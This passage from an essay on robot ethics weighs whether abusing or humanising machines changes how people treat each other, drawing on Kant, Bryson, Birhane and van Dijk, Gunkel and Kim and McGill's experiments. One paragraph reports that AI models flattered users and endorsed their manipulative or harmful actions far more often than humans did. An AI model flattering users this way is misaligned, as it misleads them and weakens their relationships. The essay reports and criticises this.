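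People who argue that behaviour towards machines is practice for behaviour towards people get their best evidence from children. Radhika Garg and Subhasree Sengupta spent an average of 58 weeks following 18 families that used a voice assistant at home. They found that children gave it loud commands in an aggressive tone, then began using that tone with friends and family. One parent said that their son would start shouting if they didn't listen, because Google responded to shouting and he thought his parents would too.

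The parent's explanation is plausible, since the boy could have learned that shouting gets results without becoming cruel. But small children shouted at their parents before voice assistants existed, and without a comparison with similar families who had no assistant, we can't tell how much Google's assistant contributed to his shouting.

An experiment with 184 people, which Guingrich and Graziano also discuss, controlled the conditions better. Participants played a video game with a helpful partner they believed was either a human or a computer, and later decided how much to give a stranger. Those who thought a human had helped them gave more, and had higher expectations of getting something back, than those who thought a computer had. This fits the idea that experiences with a being carry over more readily when we think of it as human. However, the experiment tested reactions to kindness,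 and nobody in it abused a machine.

### Norm leakage

For decades, psychologists have studied how people apply the manners they use with each other to computers. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (2026), Gu, Chen and colleagues suggest that people may now also bring habits from chatbots into conversations with humans, which they call norm leakage. Chatbots like ChatGPT, which run on large language models (LLMs), obey curt orders at once, never take offence and never need an apology, and the researchers think people may get used to this.

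The clearest evidence they cite comes from experiments by Tey and colleagues with 1,261 participants in total. Everyone dealt with the same language model, but the researchers told some participants it was an AI and others it was a human named Alex. Those who thought they were dealing with an AI wrote in a more demanding way and showed less positive emotion. Afterwards, they judged an unrelated person's work more harshly, by 0.24 standard deviations. If the judgements follow a bell curve, the average person in the AI group was harsher than about 59 per cent of the other group.

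This is much better evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the groups and then measured how they treated a human being. Random assignment rules out the explanation that rude people are rude to everyone. But the result doesn't show that people learned harshness by being curt with the machine, because talking to a supposed AI may have put them in a worse mood. Marking somebody's work severely a few minutes later is also much less serious than cruelty.

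The result also fits poorly with the schema theory. Guingrich and Graziano expect the most carry-over when people treat the machine as a conscious being, yet in these experiments the people who thought their partner was human were kinder afterwards. They could answer that the AI's fluent replies activated the schema for a mind, while the label "AI" made people feel free to be brusque with it. That might be right, but if the theory can explain either outcome, this result gives it little support.

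In the other experiments on unkind machines that Gu and colleagues describe, the machine mistreated the person. Ashley Harrell and Margaret Traeger ran economic games with 4,171 people, who made over 83,000 decisions. People who had played with uncooperative bots cooperated less with human partners afterwards, and playing with bots of any kind reduced their concern for others. Zhang and colleagues found that people whom an AI had treated unfairly were less willing to punish a human who had wronged somebody else. (Another of the experiments, by Kim and McGill, examines whether humanlike machines make people seem less human.) These results suggest that bad experiences with machines can affect how we deal with people, but they concern people who were treated badly, whereas Kant worried about how mistreating an animal affects the person who does it.

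Flattery from a machine may do as much harm as rudeness towards it. Gu and colleagues report that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human respondents did, even when users described manipulating or harming someone. After a single conversation with a flattering model, people were less willing to take responsibility for a quarrel and repair the relationship. This could happen even to users who are always polite to the machine.

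Gu and colleagues admit that nearly all of this evidence is short-term. In one four-week study, heavier users of chatbots spent less time with real people, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so lonely people may have talked to the chatbots more. They also acknowledge that someone might practise patience with a machine and become more patient with people.

The two theories lead to different advice for designers. Guingrich and Graziano want AI systems to encourage kindness and avoid rewarding abuse. They approve of a change to Siri, which used to answer a sexual insult with "I'd blush if I could" and now declines to respond. By their reasoning, Claude's ability to end an abusive conversation could benefit the user too, because it removes the reward. Gu and colleagues also want systems to push back on demeaning requests, but they suggest giving some of them voices that don't sound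 human, so that users distinguish machines from people. This may be the safer proposal, because it reduces carry-over of every kind, but it would also prevent anyone from learning patience from a chatbot.

### Animals and violent games

Researchers have studied cruelty to animals, Kant's original example, for longer. In 1999, Arnold Arluke and his colleagues compared 153 people prosecuted for cruelty to animals in Massachusetts with 153 of their neighbours. The animal abusers were about five times as likely to have a record of violent crime, but their cruelty was no more likely to come before their other offences than after them. If hurting animals led people to hurt humans, as Kant argued, the cruelty should usually have come first. A simpler explanation is that violent people hurt whatever animals or people are around them.

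Violent video games resemble robot abuse in that no victim feels anything. Researchers disagree about whether the games make players more aggressive, and any effect appears to be small. In 2018, Anna Prescott and her colleagues combined 24 studies that had followed more than 17,000 young people over time. Those who played violent games became slightly more physically aggressive than those who didn't, even after allowing for their initial aggression. In 2019, Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein compared the gaming of about 1,000 British teenagers with their parents' or carers' reports of aggressive behaviour, and found no link.

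The evidence from games and animal abuse doesn't settle whether mistreating robots affects how people treat each other. A robot that screams when kicked is more lifelike than a figure on a screen, so the effect could be larger than that of games. But if Johnson and Verdicchio are right that comparing robots with animals is misleading, the danger may be much smaller than the record of animal abusers suggests.

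Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to either insult a humanlike robot or talk to it politely every day for a month. They would tell half of each group that the robot might be conscious and the other half that it certainly wasn't. They would then observe how the participants treated a clumsy stranger, and check again some months later. If the schema theory is right, insulting the robot should worsen behaviour most among people who thought it might be conscious. An ethics committee would have to consider this risk of making some participants treat others worse.

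## Does treating machines as persons lower the standing of human beings?

Kant would have no reason to worry about a man who is kind to his household robot for twenty years. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who later became a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, would still worry, because the man has spent time and affection on an object. She thinks that if many people do the same, human beings will get less of both, and that calling machines human will make the word mean less for everyone else.

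### Servants you own

In the mid-1990s Bryson worked on a humanoid robot that didn't function, but well-educated colleagues told her, unprompted, that it would be unethical to unplug it. Her paper about this, "Just an Artifact", made little impression, and neither did a second version under another title. She picked a more provocative title for her third attempt, according to *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast Imaginary Worlds.

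In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson uses "slaves" to mean "servants you own", and she says explicitly that she doesn't mean people you own. She makes four main claims:

1. Servants are useful, and there is nothing wrong with having them as long as no human being is degraded.
2. Something can serve us without being a person, as a robot does.
3. People are entitled to own robots, and it is natural that they should.
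4. Nobody should encourage owners to believe that their robots are persons.

Her case for ownership is that people design robots and choose their goals, or at least how the robots acquire them. A robot can't mind being frustrated unless somebody programs it to, and she sees no reason to do that. She thinks we can abuse a robot only as we can abuse a piano, by damaging it wastefully.

That conclusion is premature if engineers might build a feeling machine by accident. Bryson makes the builders responsible for preventing this, and says they must make robots to which their owners will owe nothing. She wants them to mass-produce the bodies, back up the memories elsewhere and avoid a human shape where they can. Then nobody would hesitate to save a human being rather than a robot from a fire. The passenger who rescued ASIMO while a stranger drowned made the mistake she wants to prevent.

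Bryson says in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to". She argues that we can't simply discover what standing an AI should have, because societies construct both their ethics and their machines. Hilary Putnam also thought people had to decide the status of robots, but he would have welcomed his imaginary robot Oscar into the community, whereas Bryson would rather nobody built Oscar at all.

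Her advice is useful to a manufacturer, but it doesn't help the judge in *Star Trek* who has to rule on Data, because Data has already been built. If someone ignores the advice and builds a person, that person's claims are as good as anyone else's.

### Misplaced care and misplaced blame

Bryson thinks humans have limited time and attention for relationships, and that radio, television and computer games have used up more and more of both by imitating companionship ever more closely. Robots would take this further. Some drivers have already caused fatal accidents while distracted by Tamagotchis, electronic toy pets that need regular care.

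She says the downside of caring for a robot is whatever the owner gives up for it, which she accepts may be nothing. Isolated old people are healthier if they have a dog, and a robot might do some of them good too. The kind man's twenty years were a waste if he neglected his friends, but not if he would otherwise have watched television alone. This part of her argument therefore depends on how people would otherwise spend their time, and she doesn't have much evidence about robot owners.

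Bryson also worries about blame. Some roboticists were suggesting that battlefield robots might make more ethical decisions than soldiers. Bryson replies that people make the decisions, and that blaming the robot would be like blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees, and ignoring the commanders responsible for conditions there. She gives an everyday example of an unstaffed railway station, where nobody can apologise or get you a taxi to the airport when the six o'clock train fails to stop on a Sunday morning.

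In the station example, a company sheds responsibility even though nobody mistakes the ticket machine for a person, so companies evidently don't need confused ideas about robots to do this. Legal personhood could make it easier, though. In *Digital Persons?* (2022), a Philosophy Talk radio discussion, Bryson objects to a European proposal for synthetic legal persons because designers could escape liability for what their products do.

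Her point about blame counts against treating robots as moral agents, but not against treating them as moral patients. People can wrong a dog, and the law still holds its owner responsible when it bites someone. We could likewise forbid people to torment robots while holding manufacturers liable for the robots' mistakes.

### What Bryson said later about the title

In the blog post *clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) says she no longer uses the line "robots should be slaves" in talks. She had assumed everybody agreed that humans can't be slaves, so she expected the line to make it obvious that robots aren't human. She later realised that nobody can use the word "slave" without invoking its human history. In a 2021 update, she adds that the metaphor may now seem insane, but that electrical engineers had long called some components "masters" and others "slaves", and were beginning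 to reconsider.

Bryson stands by the argument, but it doesn't cover many of fiction's best-known artificial people. She regards the beings in *R.U.R.* and *Blade Runner* as modified clones, which would inherit the troubles that apes have with being subordinate. In her view, owning them would be unethical and would damage them permanently. In a 2016 update, she agrees that nobody should own any moral subject. But she thinks that, given political and economic realities, people will own whatever they manufacture, so they shouldn't manufacture moral subjects.

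This is also Bryson's best reply to Steve Petersen, who defends making a person who loves doing laundry, as long as nobody owns that person. Bryson could accept that this would be harmless in his imaginary world and still doubt that any real company would build such a person and then set her free.

### The wheelchair and the delivery robot

In *Robot Rights?*, Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk share Bryson's priorities but argue that she concedes too much by calling robots slaves, because the word implies that a robot is the kind of being someone could dehumanise. Drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, they describe human life as the life of a body that acts in a world it shares with other people. Tools extend that life, as a cane extends a blind person's reach. In their view, robots are tools of this kind and can't be denied rights because they were never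 candidates for them.

They admit that the case for robot rights is perfectly reasonable if a human being is a complicated physical system that engineers could in principle reproduce. They reject that assumption, but many philosophers accept it, including Putnam when he invented Oscar. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, 2024) makes the same case against robot rights at greater length.

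Readers who aren't persuaded by Birhane and van Dijk's view of human life can still take their practical complaint seriously. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, who uses a wheelchair, described how a delivery robot had trapped her on the road by blocking the ramp to the pavement. Birhane and van Dijk say that to debate the robot's right to be there is "like protecting the gun instead of the victim". They also mention robot vacuum cleaners that map their owners' homes, and the badly paid workers who label images for supposedly autonomous systems. *A Misdirected Application Of AI Ethics*, which they wrote for general readers, begins with Ian McEwan's novel *Machines Like Me*, whose robots have feelings and desires, and argues that philosophers should be thinking about the people real machines are harming instead of about such beings.

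Birhane and van Dijk also object to the way some defenders of robot rights argue. David Gunkel points out that people have classed slaves, women and foreigners as less than human, and suspects that the same habit lies behind opposition to robot rights. Mark Coeckelbergh writes that "we have emancipated slaves, women, and some animals" and wonders whether robots might be next. Birhane and van Dijk think this "we" suggests a white Western man's point of view, even if Coeckelbergh didn't intend it. They fear that such reasoning could end with enlightened men telling the women and slaves they freed not to complain if robots come next. They also think that listing women alongside robots demeans the women without helping the robots. This criticism is fair, though a philosopher could drop the list and still ask whether a machine might suffer.

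Before Birhane and van Dijk made the complaint about diversion, Gunkel (2019) had quoted a similar one in slides for a talk, from someone who called machine rights "a distraction" and "fairy tale stuff". He presents the remark as one of the ways people make the question unthinkable. The remark may have that effect, but it could also be true.

Gunkel gives a better defence of robot rights in Sentience Institute's podcast interview *David Gunkel on robot rights* (2022). He says robot rights need not resemble human rights. Twelve American states had recently given delivery robots the rights of pedestrians so that everyone would know who may use a crossing, and none of them had to decide whether the robots were persons. Gunkel thinks rights are simply a tool for settling competing claims in a shared space. He also says current machines have no interests of their own, so he isn't asking anyone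 to put a robot's welfare before a human being's.

At least in law, this answers the claim that a robot is the wrong kind of thing to have rights, since a legislature can give rights to a delivery robot as it can to a company. But it does little to help Ackerman. If a company's robot has a pedestrian's rights, it may have as good a claim to the ramp as she does. A law that made robots give way to people would protect her, and it wouldn't matter much whether lawyers called it a limit on the robot's rights or a traffic regulation.

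Defenders can also ask for evidence that the debate diverts attention from human welfare. A philosopher who gave up writing about robot rights might turn to the working conditions of image labellers, but she might also turn to an unrelated topic. Birhane and van Dijk don't measure this. They can reply that the debate is harmful in another way, because a company benefits when people talk about its product as an independent being and forget who deployed it. That seems right about the delivery robot, but it is harder to apply to someone who argues that an android can be wronged and that its manufacturer is wronging it.

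### Dancing robots and tired workers

Bryson and her allies mostly argue from examples. The consumer researchers Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill tested part of the worry in *AI-induced dehumanization* (2024), which reports five experiments on whether seeing a humanlike mind in a machine changes how people think about workers.

Their theory relies on two known psychological effects, assimilation and contrast. In assimilation, a judgement about one thing drifts towards a judgement about something similar. For example, people who have just thought about a politician in a scandal say they trust politicians in general less. In the contrast effect, the judgement moves away from an example that seems too extreme to be typical. People rate themselves as more athletic after comparing themselves with a former racing driver, but less athletic after comparing themselves with the basketball player Michael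 Jordan.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a woman rates the humanness of people in general at 90 out of 100 and that of a simple robot at 20. The robot is so unlike a person that it doesn't affect her view of people. Then she meets a robot that seems to have feelings and rates it at 40. She now thinks of robots and people as somewhat alike, and her rating of people moves a tenth of the way towards the robot's, from 90 to 85, even though she has learned nothing bad about people. If the robot could also see through walls, she might decide that it was a different sort of thing, and her rating of people might rise to 93.

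In Study 1, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot. Some saw it dance, and others saw it do parkour. Both groups read the same description of it as a search-and-rescue machine. The participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, their support for three proposals to save money or effort at workers' expense.

| Proposal | After the dance | After the parkour |
|---|---|---|
| Replace factory workers' meals with shakes | 2.14 | 1.70 |
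| House workers in tiny capsule rooms | 3.88 | 3.30 |
| Track warehouse workers' movements with wristbands | 2.97 | 2.58 |
| Average | 3.04 | 2.64 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one for the wristbands. Those who saw the dance also attributed more mind to the robot, 3.29 against 2.81. They didn't want power any more than the others did or think less of human beings, so Kim and McGill doubt that the dancing robot made them feel threatened.

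Study 2 used the same videos with 451 people, who then rated human beings in general on statements such as that a person would be "mechanical and cold, like a robot". Higher scores meant more dehumanisation. When the robot had fairly ordinary abilities, the dance raised the score from 2.99 to 3.32. Among participants who read that the robot also had infrared, ultraviolet, X-ray and thermal vision, the dance lowered the score from 3.16 to 2.83. This is good evidence for the theory, because if thinking about a clever robot were enough to make human beings look inferior, a robot with X-ray vision should have made them look even worse.

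In Study 3, 651 people read about one of three invented medical programs: a virtual therapist that responded to subtle emotions, a program that made complex diagnoses, or one that summarised survey answers. Dehumanisation scores averaged 3.12 among people who read about the therapist, compared with 2.92 for the diagnostic program and 2.86 for the survey program. Participants saw the diagnostic program as more capable of thought than the survey program but no more capable of feeling, and it had no significant effect on how they saw people. Reading about the therapist mainly made people seem colder and more mechanical, which is one of the two kinds of dehumanisation that Nick Haslam distinguishes. It didn't clearly make them seem more like animals, which is the other kind.

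In the last two studies, participants made a choice. In Study 4, 280 people read an article that described AI as either good or bad at understanding emotions. They rated AI and an ordinary stranger on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mature human being). They also learned that they might win a $25 gift card, read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses, and chose between a card for Amazon and one for the retailer Costco. In Study 5, 331 people read about a virtual assistant for customer service, rated it and a human operator on the same scale, and decided whether to give a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of customer service staff.

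| What participants read | Rating of the machine | Rating of the human | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 4: AI is good with emotions | 40.9 | 77.8 | 65% chose Amazon |
| Study 4: AI is bad with emotions | 26.6 | 83.4 | 52% chose Amazon |
| Study 5: the assistant adapts to customers' emotions | 38.6 | 83.7 | 37% donated |
| Study 5: the assistant summarises customers' details | 28.1 | 88.3 | 50% donated |

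In both studies the more emotional machine got a higher rating and the human being a lower one, as in the invented example.

### Small effects and rival explanations

The headline of LSE's news story *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* goes well beyond the experiments, in which no participant dealt with a worker. In the story, Kim says more cautiously that people "may start treating real humans more like machines".

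The effects are small to moderate. In Study 1 the groups differed by 0.38 standard deviations, so the average person who saw the dance was more willing to accept the harsh conditions than about 65 per cent of those who saw the parkour. On average, both groups still disapproved of the conditions. In Study 3 the differences in overall dehumanisation were about half as large. In the last two studies, ratings of human beings fell by five or six points out of 100 but remained far higher than those of the machines.

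Kim and McGill registered all five studies in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They also report three further experiments that support the theory, though these aren't independent replications. In one, people who read about an exercise mirror that sent encouraging messages were more willing to accept poor working conditions than those who read about its accurate measurements. The participants were paid volunteers on Prolific, a website for online surveys, and they answered minutes after a short video or text. Nobody knows whether the effect would last even a day, or whether it would grow or fade in someone who lived with a robot for years.

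The choices involving money are the most realistic part of the research, but also the easiest to explain in other ways. The article that described AI as bad with emotions also praised "intrinsic human empathy", so it may have raised readers' opinion of people, whereas the theory is that the other article lowered it. The more enthusiastic article could have made readers like technology companies, including Amazon. In Study 5, the less emotional assistant prepared its summaries for a human operator, which would have reminded readers of the staff who needed the donation.

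Kim and McGill tested whether the description of the machine made it seem more human, whether this made people seem less human, and whether that in turn changed the choice. This chain was statistically significant in both studies, but a rough comparison of the figures suggests that it accounts for less than a tenth of the effect on choices, so most of the effect seems to have another cause. The first three studies avoid the problems with the articles, and they are better evidence that seeing feelings in a machine can slightly lower our view of people than that it makes us treat anyone badly.

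None of the participants treated a machine as a person, either. Even after watching Atlas dance, they rated its capacity for feeling at only 1.76 on the seven-point scale. According to the theory, people lose standing because they seem similar to something with a lower rating. The danger therefore comes from machines that seem to have part of a mind. If everyone rated an android like Data as highly as a human being, seeming similar to it would not lower people's standing.

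That may not reassure anyone who expects androids soon, because De Freitas's participants saw very little consciousness even in imaginary perfect robots. But Kim and McGill deliberately left out robots with realistic skin and hair. They suggest that such robots might threaten people's sense of being human, and that people might respond by seeing more humanity in one another.

### Seeing a mind and abusing it

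Kim and McGill's result is compatible with the carry-over hypothesis, on which cruelty to machines makes people crueller to each other. The two may seem to conflict, since the first seems to be a reason to see less mind in machines and the second a reason to treat them better. But assimilation concerns how much mind people see in a machine, while carry-over concerns how they treat it, and someone who believes that a robot has feelings can be either gentle or vicious to it.

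| | Is kind to the machine | Abuses the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sees feelings in it | Assimilation: people may seem slightly less human. Carry-over: no harm, and perhaps more patience with people | Both predict harm to people |
| Sees no feelings in it | Neither predicts harm | Assimilation: no harm. Carry-over: perhaps some harm |

The bottom-right cell is uncertain because Guingrich and Graziano expect carry-over mainly when the user sees a mind in the machine. If they are right, a machine that seems to have feelings is risky on both accounts, and Bryson's advice to make robots look and act like tools would reduce both risks.

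The month-long experiment suggested earlier, in which people either insult a robot or talk to it politely, could test assimilation as well as carry-over. If Kim and McGill are right, participants who think the robot might be conscious would see slightly less humanity in other people, even if they had always been polite to it.

If an android can feel, its owner can't solve the problem by telling herself that it is a tool. A five-point drop in her ratings of strangers wouldn't justify tormenting it, and there are gentler remedies. Kim and McGill suggest that a virtual assistant handing over a call could tell the customer that the next speaker will be a person. They haven't tested this, but it would cost the company very little and wouldn't harm the android.
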